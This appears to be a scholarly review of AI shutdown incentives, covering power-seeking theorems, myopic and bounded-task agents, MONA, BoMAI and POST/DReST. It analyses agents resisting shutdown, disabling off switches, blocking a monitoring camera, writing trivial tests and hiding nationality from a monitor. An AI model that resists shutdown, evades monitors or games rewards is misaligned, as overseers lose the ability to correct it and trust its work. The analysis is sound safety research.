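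Saklakov, in a preprint by a single author, gives a general formula for the γ above which an agent gains by removing a hazard of p per step, if acting costs it only one step's reward. At 1 point per step, acting is worth γ/(1−γ) and carrying on is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)). These are equal when

(1−p)γ² − 2γ + 1 = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

γ* = (1−√p)/(1−p)

This simplifies to 1/(1+√p), and the corresponding effective horizon is 1 + 1/√p steps.

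| Hazard per step | Expected lifetime | Lowest γ at which acting pays | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 steps | 0.76 | 4.2 steps |
| 1% | 100 steps | 0.91 | 11 steps |
| 0.01% | 10,000 steps | 0.990 | 101 steps |

An agent doesn't have to look as far ahead as its expected shutdown to gain from preventing it. When the expected lifetime grows a hundredfold, the horizon the agent needs grows only about tenfold. Within the model, this is good evidence for the far-sighted view, because ordinary values of γ are high enough to make prevention worthwhile when acting loses the agent almost no points. The more points it loses by acting, the higher γ must be. With γ = 0.9 and a hazard of 10 per cent, for instance, the agent will act only if it loses fewer than 3.74 points by doing so.

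Saklakov also notes that if people expect the agent to gain by taking control, they have a reason to shut it down first. An agent that anticipates this faces a higher hazard. In the table, raising the hazard from 1 to 10 per cent lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.76, so suspicion could give less patient agents a reason to take control.

The preprint overstates how general this is. In Proposition 1, it claims that almost all reward functions favour preventing shutdown, and that the exceptions have a total probability of zero. It bases this on the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but those guarantee only that at least half of the permutations don't favour shutdown. In the hub example, a tenth of reward functions still favour being off as the discount factor approaches 1. That fraction shrinks towards zero only if the number of rooms grows without limit. Saklakov's thresholds don't depend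 on Proposition 1, because Saklakov assumes from the start that running earns reward and being off doesn't.

### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems can't support the fear that artificial agents will permanently disempower humanity. He first objects that they address a different question. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that values other things may likewise decline to sacrifice them for power. POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve whatever it wants, so an agent that wants to save whales seeks POWER when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

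According to Thorstad, shutdown avoidance explains why a hostile system would be hard to switch off, but not why it would be hostile. This seems right, and it weakens the inference from the theorems to catastrophe. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that many goals give an agent some reason to stay on. An agent devoted to whales would also lose by being shut down, unless it expected someone else to do the work equally well.

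Thorstad's second argument also threatens the narrower claim. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. In the hub example, replacing off with 90 such states gives 99 permanent states, and random rewards will make a Dreamland state the best of them 10 times out of 11. An agent that was 90 per cent likely to avoid shutdown is now about 91 per cent likely to prefer Dreamland, which is just as useless to it in practice as shutdown.

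A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then agents would be easy to make harmless. They could instead reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting. If 90 states can deserve the same treatment as one, we can infer little about how an agent will value shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

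Thorstad overstates what the theorems show when he uses Proposition 6.9 to present shutdown avoidance in the paper's main example as holding at every discount factor. In that example, the agent has to pass through the entrance to a room before it can settle anywhere, so the paths don't match step for step. Turner and colleagues instead rely on the average-reward result for shutdown.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines an agent that assigns 3 points to being off, 2 points to each of two states in one room, 1 point to each of two states in another and nothing to the rest. It will choose to shut down, even though, if it maximises average reward, shutdown would be strictly best under only about 19 per cent of the permutations of its rewards. That percentage would matter only if training could easily have given the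 agent one of the other permutations. Thorstad compares this with his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. Somebody could swap those two values on paper, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a robber.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. In the 2019 version, they worry that someone who specifies a reward function carelessly may get one that rewards avoiding deactivation. They write that they aren't worried about people building powerful agents with randomly selected goals. In the final version, they acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards and that some permutations are more likely in practice than others, but maintain that good rewards may be hard to specify.

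This reply treats the theorems as a warning about carelessness. How serious the warning is depends on how training shapes goals, which the theorems' formal model does not cover. Thorstad is optimistic about training. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a chat is weak evidence about how an agent will act during a long task.

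One can also defend the far-sighted view without counting states. A designer who rewards an agent only for completed work has in effect assigned zero reward to shutdown and to every state in Dreamland. The agent then gains from surviving, however many states lie on either side. This defense avoids both of Thorstad's objections to counting, but it makes the conclusion depend on the reward for being off rather than on the symmetry of the environment.

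### Survival and having choices

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires about entire courses of events, including which actions she takes. In any single choice between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either. She is therefore as likely to prefer shutting down as staying on in a one-off choice between them. This agrees with the hub example at γ = 0, where the agent looks only one step ahead.

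A bias appears when one choice leads to others. Suppose each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the later ones, so she will probably wait. Gallow concludes that random desires favour actions that allow more choices later. In the hub example, his reasoning gives the same answer as the theorems do for very patient agents, because Sia would choose off only if she preferred it to all nine rooms.

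But a bias towards having choices can sometimes lead an agent to risk its survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can either stay alive and end the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives a round and another remains, she gets the same choice again. With only one round, she is equally likely to play or not. With two rounds and independent, normally distributed desires about the five possible outcomes, she will play the first round about 64 per cent of the time, because playing gives her access to more outcomes she might want.

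The example works because staying alive, rather than shutdown, closes off further choices. Normally shutdown closes them off, so the bias toward staying operational and the bias toward keeping options open usually favor the same action. They can favor different actions when an agent has to take a risk to keep its options open, such as attacking its operators when failure would mean immediate shutdown. The same can happen if the safest way to stay operational is to sit in a secure place and do nothing.

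Gallow also warns that a bias towards an option doesn't make that option likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick it. The hub example gives a large majority for staying on because all nine rooms are reached through one action, but a real agent would have many ways of staying on, most of which don't involve resisting anybody. However, Gallow finds that random desires often favour keeping those desires unchanged. An agent might therefore resist even a temporary shutdown if its operators meant to alter its goals before restarting it.

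## The view that bounded tasks leave no stake in survival

Supporters of bounded tasks argue that an agent whose objective covers only the present task gains nothing by existing after the task is done, so it has no reason to resist being switched off then. They reject the starting point of the power-seeking theorems, which describe agents that can go on collecting reward for as long as they run. Their argument applies even to capable, well-informed agents. A chess robot whose objective counted only the present game could plan brilliantly up to its last move, know all about its off switch, and still lose nothing if somebody switched it off after the game.

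### Services and myopic agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) objects that studies of superintelligence usually picture a single mind-like agent with a goal. He expects advanced AI to be a growing collection of services that perform tasks, including developing new services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

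Drexler's example of a safe but potentially superintelligent service is translation. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future Google Translate that handles puns across hundreds of languages but is still just a translation app, with no goal of taking over the world. Each text is a bounded task, and its reward depends only on how well the system translates it.

Drexler holds that a system can be highly intelligent and know a great deal about the world, yet still have a narrow goal. He accepts that subgoals like survival would be useful for a wide range of goals, but denies that they would be useful for all. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't contradict him, because their general result on shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Drexler also allows that people may want some services to pursue such subgoals. For instance, the controller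 of a hospital's emergency power supply ought to keep itself running.

Writers on myopic agents reach a similar conclusion by shortening the agent's horizon instead of its task. A myopic agent neglects the later consequences of its actions. In the extreme case (γ = 0), its objective covers only its answer to the current question, so it has no instrumental reason to stay operational for the next one.

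Bounding the task and shortening the horizon have different effects partway through the task. An agent with 1,000 steps left, 1 point per step and no discounting has a stake of 1,000 points in staying operational, while a fully myopic agent in the same position has a stake of 1 point.

### When the stake is exactly zero

Suppose a task ends at step T, and let w_k be the weight that the objective gives to the reward for step k. Let r_k(on) be the reward the agent can expect to end up with for step k if it keeps running after T, and r_k(off) the reward it can expect if somebody shuts it down at T. Its stake just after the task is then

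Σ_{k>T} w_k [r_k(on) − r_k(off)] + Σ_{k≤T} w_k [r_k(on) − r_k(off)]

The sum over steps after T is what the agent would lose in later work. The sum over steps up to T is what it would lose from work it has already finished, if somebody could still change the score. Both sums are zero under these conditions:

- The objective counts no reward after the end of the task, so w_k = 0 for every later step.
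- Nothing carries over between tasks, so later tasks bring the same reward whether or not this agent keeps running.
- Nothing that happens after the end can alter the reward for the finished task.

Strictly, a designer needs only one of the two conditions on later work. An agent has no reason to survive for the sake of later reward if it ignores that reward or if its survival makes no difference to it. Securing both conditions gives some protection if one fails. In either case, the score for the finished task has to be final.

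The parcel robot shows how carry-over restores an agent's stake in survival. Suppose the robot earns 10 points on its Monday round and could earn 10 more on Tuesday. It is at risk only on Monday night, when there is a 30 per cent chance that a caretaker will scrap it if it is still in the corridor. It can avoid this by skipping one Monday delivery and hiding in a cupboard.

| What the objective counts | Stake on Monday night | Gain from hiding | Does it skip a delivery to hide? |
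|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 0 | 0 | No |
| Monday and Tuesday equally | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Monday and Tuesday equally, with an equally good replacement ready | 0 | 0 | No |
| Monday, and Tuesday at a tenth of the weight | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Monday, and four later days at a tenth of the weight each | 4 | 1.2 | Yes |

In the row with a replacement, the objective counts parcels whichever robot delivers them. The last row shows that a small weight on later tasks can be enough to make the robot hide if there are several such tasks. So if training adds up rewards across rounds, a designer who thinks of each round as a separate task may still have built a robot that hides.

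A score that can still change after the task ends has a similar effect. Suppose the objective counts only Monday's work, but the office deducts points from Monday's total when complaints arrive on Tuesday. If the robot expects to lose 2 points this way and could prevent the loss by intercepting the complaints, its stake in staying operational on Monday night is 2 points.

An agent with zero stake won't give up any reward to stay on or to switch itself off. The conditions also apply only once the task is over, and an agent interrupted before then can still lose its reward.

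### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose physical surroundings help to enforce these conditions. The agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise its total reward for the current episode, which has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

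BoMAI needs both the room and the limit to one episode. An agent that counted only the current episode but worked outside the room could still gain by taking control of its reward through the internet before the episode ended. If an agent in the room also counted later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would raise its reward the following week. With both restrictions in place, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room, and by then it has received all the reward its objective counts. It therefore gains nothing from having power outside the room or from still being on when the operator comes back.

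BoMAI can still have reasons to influence the operator during an episode. For example, it could present a convincing but wrong answer, or threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be credible, because the operator could defeat it by leaving the room and doing nothing.

Making the score final is harder. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and Cohen and colleagues ask what would happen if BoMAI tricked the operator into starting a process that altered that memory later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience is equally consistent with its reward being the number the operator typed and with its reward being the number the computer ends up storing. An agent that assumed the second when planning would have a reason to influence events after the episode. The conditions therefore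 have to hold both in the world and in the model of the world that the agent uses to plan.

The proposed remedy is to bias BoMAI toward models of the world that use little memory. Before BoMAI has any experience, the designers weight each possible model by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model may use to predict events during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, so a small β makes BoMAI less likely to adopt it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which its rewards don't depend on its effects outside the room.

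The proof assumes that accurate models of the dangerous kind need more memory than a true model of the world. Cohen and colleagues have only suggestive evidence for this. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use rose with the size of the environment. The guarantee also covers only the long run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, makes informal claims about BoMAI's behaviour before then and acknowledges that the algorithm isn't practical. BoMAI is therefore good evidence that an intelligent agent can in principle have no stake beyond its task, but nobody could build it.

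### What a short horizon costs

The main objection to short horizons is that people want AI for work whose benefits come late. A parcel robot with γ = 0, for example, never stops to recharge, so it loses all the deliveries it could have made after recharging.

BoMAI partly avoids this drawback because it plans over a whole episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor whose choices it observes. But the operator must choose the reward before anyone can try BoMAI's proposals in the outside world. If the task is to propose a cancer treatment, BoMAI is rewarded for making the proposal convincing, and for making it correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference.

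One reply is that the agent's foresight can come from someone else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r^I + r^A

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent ignores the rewards and approvals of all later steps, as if γ were 0. An overseer who knows that deliveries follow charging will give a trip to the charger high approval, so the robot will recharge without looking ahead.

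Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has no such incentive beyond the present step. The result covers shutdown too, because whether the agent is still running ten steps from now is part of a later state. The MONA agent still has an incentive to win approval, for instance by misleading the overseer about where an action will lead.

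The approval itself can also reintroduce a stake in survival. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best long-term policy, the MONA agent will behave optimally over the long term. A one-step horizon therefore needn't reduce performance, but the best long-term policy may include avoiding shutdown.

The agent in the earlier example earns 1 point per step, faces a 1 per cent hazard and can spend one step disabling its off switch. If an overseer scored actions by their long-term value at γ = 0.99, disabling the switch would earn 99 points and continuing to work would earn 50.25, counting immediate reward and approval together, so the one-step agent would disable the switch. MONA prevents this only if the overseer judges by something other than the agent's future reward. MONA's advantage is that the agent gains nothing from an obscure preparatory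 step unless the overseer sees a good reason for it.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. None of the three environments has an off switch, but Camera Dropbox comes close. An agent moves on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. An episode lasts up to 50 steps, but a camera watches the hole and ends the episode early if it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box and finish, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

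The agent has a stake in blocking the camera, because the camera would otherwise end the episode. A second box is worth 1 point and the extra steps subtract at most 0.5 points in total, so a far-sighted agent gains by blocking the camera whenever it has time.

The researchers varied the horizon from 1 step to 50. With accurate approval, the one-step agent didn't learn to block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors, at least one horizon gave strong performance without blocking. In another version, blocking the camera took up to three boxes, and the more boxes it took, the further ahead the agent could look without learning to do it. A safe horizon therefore has to be short compared with the harmful plan, and designers won't usually know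 how long that plan is.

The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in tasks of two steps:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how thorough they were. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
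- **Loan applications.** The model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the correct answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

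These results support the claim that shortening the horizon removes plans that span several steps, at least when the steps are few and the approval is reasonable, but they don't guarantee it. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which a one-step agent earns 91 points and a two-step agent loses 91, so performance doesn't always rise with the horizon. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a harmful plan, without planning the rest, because that half is itself rewarded. And an agent rewarded one step at a time in training may still learn far-sighted behavior.

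MONA also still reduces performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have difficulty producing such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

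Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval that came from a trained program instead of an exact calculation. In DeepMind's released data, a neural network under ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent of the time. Under MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between the outputs of two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

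Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The agent's low success rate may therefore be due more to the short training than to learned approval. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Long work made of short tasks

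Drexler answers the objection about usefulness by proposing that long work be divided into short tasks. He argues that high-level design work consists of distinct subtasks that don't require an agent, and that fine divisions suit real-world tasks. To design a bridge, for example, engineers could use one service to propose layouts, another to calculate loads and another to estimate costs, then choose among the results. Even if the bridge took ten years to build, no service would need an objective that extended beyond its own output.

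The combined system might still have a long horizon of its own. Drexler correctly argues that a system of rational agents need not maximise any single objective. The bridge services are an example, because no reward depends on what they achieve together. But some combinations could behave like a single agent, and Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study.

The loan experiments give some evidence about those conditions. Summarising and deciding are both short tasks. The model learned to use them as parts of one plan when training passed the reward for the decision back to the summary, but not when training kept the rewards separate.

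Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval of each summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. They still trained the summarising model one step at a time, but it learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality. Giving the tasks to separate systems therefore doesn't keep the horizon short if an early system's reward depends on the final result.

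A program that coordinates the services can also have a stake. Suppose the bridge design takes 50 one-day tasks, and a coordinating program earns 100 points when the design is complete. Each service's stake is zero once it has handed in its work. Halfway through the project, a coordinator that is sure to finish and doesn't discount has a stake of 100 points. With γ = 0.9 per day, its stake is about 7 points because the reward is 25 days away. The coordinator has a reason to keep itself running and to keep enough services available, but no reason to protect any one service that it can easily replace. If the engineers coordinate the services themselves, no program has this stake.

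Drexler expects people to keep the role of coordinator, because he thinks competition gives them little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. This economic forecast seems the least secure part of his answer. An owner who wants a system to earn money for months with hardly any supervision has an obvious reason to automate the coordinator too. Drexler also warns that advanced AI services could make it easier to develop dangerous agents.

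## The view that the value given to being off matters more than the horizon

Supporters of far-sighted self-protection and supporters of bounded tasks both usually assume that an agent earns reward while running and none while off. A designer can change either value, and on a third view that choice matters more than how far ahead the agent looks. The reward baseline, meaning the reward for an ordinary running step relative to being off, determines whether the agent gains or loses by staying on, while the horizon determines how much.

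### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose nobody can switch off the parcel robot, and it has two policies, one that earns 0.6 points per step and one that earns 0.5. At γ = 0.99 these are worth 60 and 50 points. If the designer deducts 2 points from every step, they are worth −140 and −150, and the first is still better. Adding a constant c to every step adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1−γ), to the value of every policy, so the constant can't change which policy is best.

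An off switch changes this, because the robot receives the constant only while it is running, and being off is still worth 0. The deduction lowers the value of running from 60 points to −140, so the robot now does better to be off. The robot's stake in running has changed by c/(1−γ), which is −200. If the designer had also made the deduction on every step in the shutdown state, the stake would have stayed at 60.

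The next table applies this to an agent that earns 1 point per step before any deduction.

| Constant added (c) | Net reward per running step | Stake at γ = 0.9 | Stake at γ = 0.99 | Stake at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | −10 | −100 | −1,000 |

For the agent in the last row, weaker discounting gives a stronger reason to be off. A deadline doesn't change the sign of its stake either. With ten steps left and no discounting, the stake is −10, so the agent gains by stopping before its task is over.

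This division between size and sign depends on constant rewards. Suppose each step costs the robot 1 point, and on the tenth step it also receives 20 points for a delivery and finishes. Its stake at the start is about 1.2 points at γ = 0.9 and about −2 at γ = 0.5, and the sign changes at a γ of about 0.87. In much useful work the costs come before the benefits, so the horizon helps determine whether the agent has any reason to keep running.

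### Agents that end their episodes early

Designers often deduct a little reward at each step to make an agent hurry, as in Camera Dropbox. This can backfire if the agent can end the episode by failing. Suppose each step deducts 1 point, an episode lasts up to 100 steps, and crashing into a wall ends it immediately. An agent that hasn't yet learned the task loses 100 points if it keeps trying, but only 1 point if it crashes on the first step.

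*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) reports a similar result in simulated agents that had to move an object to a target. Agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, found the quickest way to self-destruct. The paper's explanation is that they predicted more negative reward from any other course of action. An agent trained with a third algorithm, A2C, just rotated around its starting position, so an incentive to quit doesn't guarantee that training will find a way to do it.

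An agent's prospects could be poor in the study's next experiment, where the reference performance before the extended training was an average loss of 95 points over 99 steps, with no successes. To make learning easier, the experiment started with the object near its target and gradually increased the distance as the agents succeeded. An agent's stake in continuing depends on what it can achieve, so the same reward function can give an unskilled agent a reason to quit and a skilled one a reason to carry on.

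### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that the baseline can matter even if nobody has assigned a reward to being off. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run AIXI. At each step AIXI receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, and predicts the next one with a weighted mixture of possible models of its environment.

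Ordinary probabilities for the next percept add up to 1, but AIXI's can add up to less. Some programs in the mixture may run for ever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Mathematicians call such a defective set of probabilities a semimeasure. If ν(e | h, a) is the probability of percept e after history h and action a, the missing probability is

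L = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a)

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. AIXI chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it can never act again. For example, the parcel robot might assign a probability of 0.6 to a percept with 1 point and 0.3 to a percept with 0 points. The remaining 0.1 is its estimated chance of death.

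An agent calculates expected reward by multiplying each possible reward by its probability and adding the results. The missing 0.1 of probability adds nothing to this sum, just as it would if it were the probability of entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Martin and colleagues prove the equivalence by building a second environment with an extra percept for death, which has a reward of 0, occurs with the missing probability, and repeats forever once it occurs. Every policy has the same value in both environments, so the agent behaves as if death were worth 0, although nothing in its design assigns death that value.

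The consequences are clearest for an agent that already knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or positive, and at least one action has a value other than zero, the agent will never choose certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it will choose certain immediate death whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that rewards between 0 and 1 become rewards between −1 and 0, therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

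That subtraction wouldn't change the agent's choices in an ordinary model in which probabilities add up to 1, because every possible future would lose the same amount. In AIXI's model, the missing probability has no reward to subtract from, so the value of death stays at 0 while the value of every other future falls. The proofs don't depend on how steeply the agent discounts, which makes them the best theoretical support for the third view. But they require all the rewards to lie on one side of zero. If rewards are mixed, as for the robot with a 20-point delivery, the discount factor can still determine whether the agent prefers to stay on.

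An agent that has to learn about its environment never observes its own death. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to a 1 per cent risk of death on every step and to no risk at all. After surviving 100 steps, it should put the probability that the risk exists at about 27 per cent, and after 500 steps at less than 1 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero along the course of action it takes, even if that course is dangerous. It can still believe that other actions would kill it, because an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about jumping. Such an agent still has reason to survive, but it sees less and less reason to give up reward for protection against a danger it has repeatedly survived.

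### Shutdown as a goal

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. Designers wouldn't need to specify or enforce a shutdown condition, which a clever agent might subvert. But Martin and colleagues accept that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is also a hard design problem.

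In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of working. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed designing the agent so that it gets shut down by doing useful work. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that the agent might instead misbehave so that people shut it down, or do serious harm to ensure nobody can turn it on again.

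A long horizon makes this danger worse. Suppose the agent with a net reward of −1 per step has γ = 0.99, and people will shut it down after one step if it misbehaves and never otherwise. If it behaves, its total discounted reward is −100 points. If it misbehaves, it loses 1 point for the step plus whatever penalty the designer has attached, so any penalty below 99 points is too small to deter it. At γ = 0.9, the threshold is only 9 points.

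### Aiming for a stake of zero

A designer might avoid both problems by giving being off exactly the same value as running. This is easy when rewards are constant, as the row of zeros in the table shows. In practice, the designer has to estimate what running will earn, and a long horizon multiplies any error. If the estimate is too low by a tenth of a point per step, the agent has a stake in staying on of 1 point at γ = 0.9 and 100 points at γ = 0.999. A fixed value also doesn't adjust as the agent's prospects change during the day, so the parcel robot would have a reason to stay on when there were many parcels and to be off when there were few.

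Utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, replaces the fixed baseline with a correction that matches what the robot expects to earn by staying on. If it expects 50 points, shutdown gives it 50 points, and if its prospects fall to 20, shutdown gives it 20. The robot then has no reason to prefer staying on to shutting down, whatever the value of γ. The known weakness is that the agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. If its off switch came loose, the robot wouldn't give up even one delivery to have the switch repaired.

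### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley and colleagues propose an agent that doesn't compare long and short runs at all. They call a complete course of events up to shutdown a trajectory, and they want agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). It has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which shutdown comes after the same length of time.
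- The agent lacks a preference between any two trajectories in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Suppose the parcel robot's round can end at six o'clock or at eight. If the round ends at six, the robot prefers ten deliveries to nine, and if it ends at eight, the robot prefers fifteen to fourteen. If the robot can choose between ten deliveries by six and fifteen by eight, it picks at random.

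Lacking a preference differs from valuing the two options equally. If the robot valued ten deliveries by six exactly as much as fifteen by eight, adding a sixteenth delivery would make it prefer the longer round. A robot that satisfies POST would still choose at random. No single scale of value can represent its preferences, so its stake in survival can't be calculated by subtracting the value of shutdown from the value of running. Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons don't apply to such a robot, because they assume that an agent can rank every pair of options. The discount factor can still make the agent prefer to finish its work sooner within a run of a given length.

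Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to satisfy POST will be neutral about how long it runs, meaning that it never gives anything up to move probability from one length to another. This is their reply to the worry that an agent that chooses at random between lengths would also decide at random whether to resist shutdown. They point out that an agent in the real world can rarely choose how long it will run. It chooses between lotteries, in which each action gives some probability to each possible length, and they expect it to be neutral in these cases.

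A test question in a later study illustrates what neutrality requires. A language model has to summarise a legal case and can first write a script that makes an early shutdown less likely, but doing so would lower the quality of its work.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
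| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A model that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral model doesn't, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

The step from POST to neutrality relies on further assumptions. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that satisfied POST without being neutral to a person who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin. They expect training to remove such self-defeating behaviour from advanced agents. They also assume that resisting shutdown always puts the agent at some disadvantage compared with an available way of allowing it. If an agent could delay its shutdown without any disadvantage, neutrality would give it no reason to refrain. They call the full argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

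### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same short task many times in a row, and each repetition is a mini-episode. In mini-episode i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here k is the number of lengths available, a is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the current length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs, because a perfect run of any length scores 1 before the other factor applies.

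That other factor lowers the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets 0.59 for another perfect long run and 1.69 for a perfect short one. It can't alternate between them, because the designers prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Over 32 mini-episodes, an agent that always chooses the long run collects about 15.9 points, while one that chooses each length with equal probability averages about 32.7. Thornley and colleagues prove that, over any series of two or more mini-episodes, every policy with the highest expected return chooses all lengths equally often and does as well as possible within each.

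They measure these two properties separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ_l Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. A 90 to 10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it chose.

### Results in gridworlds

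The first agents learned to move around a small grid, with four moves before shutdown and a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 points without the extra moves and 3 with them. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin within reach whether or not they pressed it.

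In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks. They trained the agents for 100 million steps with PPO and A2C, then tested them in 200 gridworlds based on designs not used in training.

| Agents | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One gridworld, ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| One gridworld, DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| Unseen gridworlds, PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
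| Unseen gridworlds, PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| Unseen gridworlds, A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| Unseen gridworlds, A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

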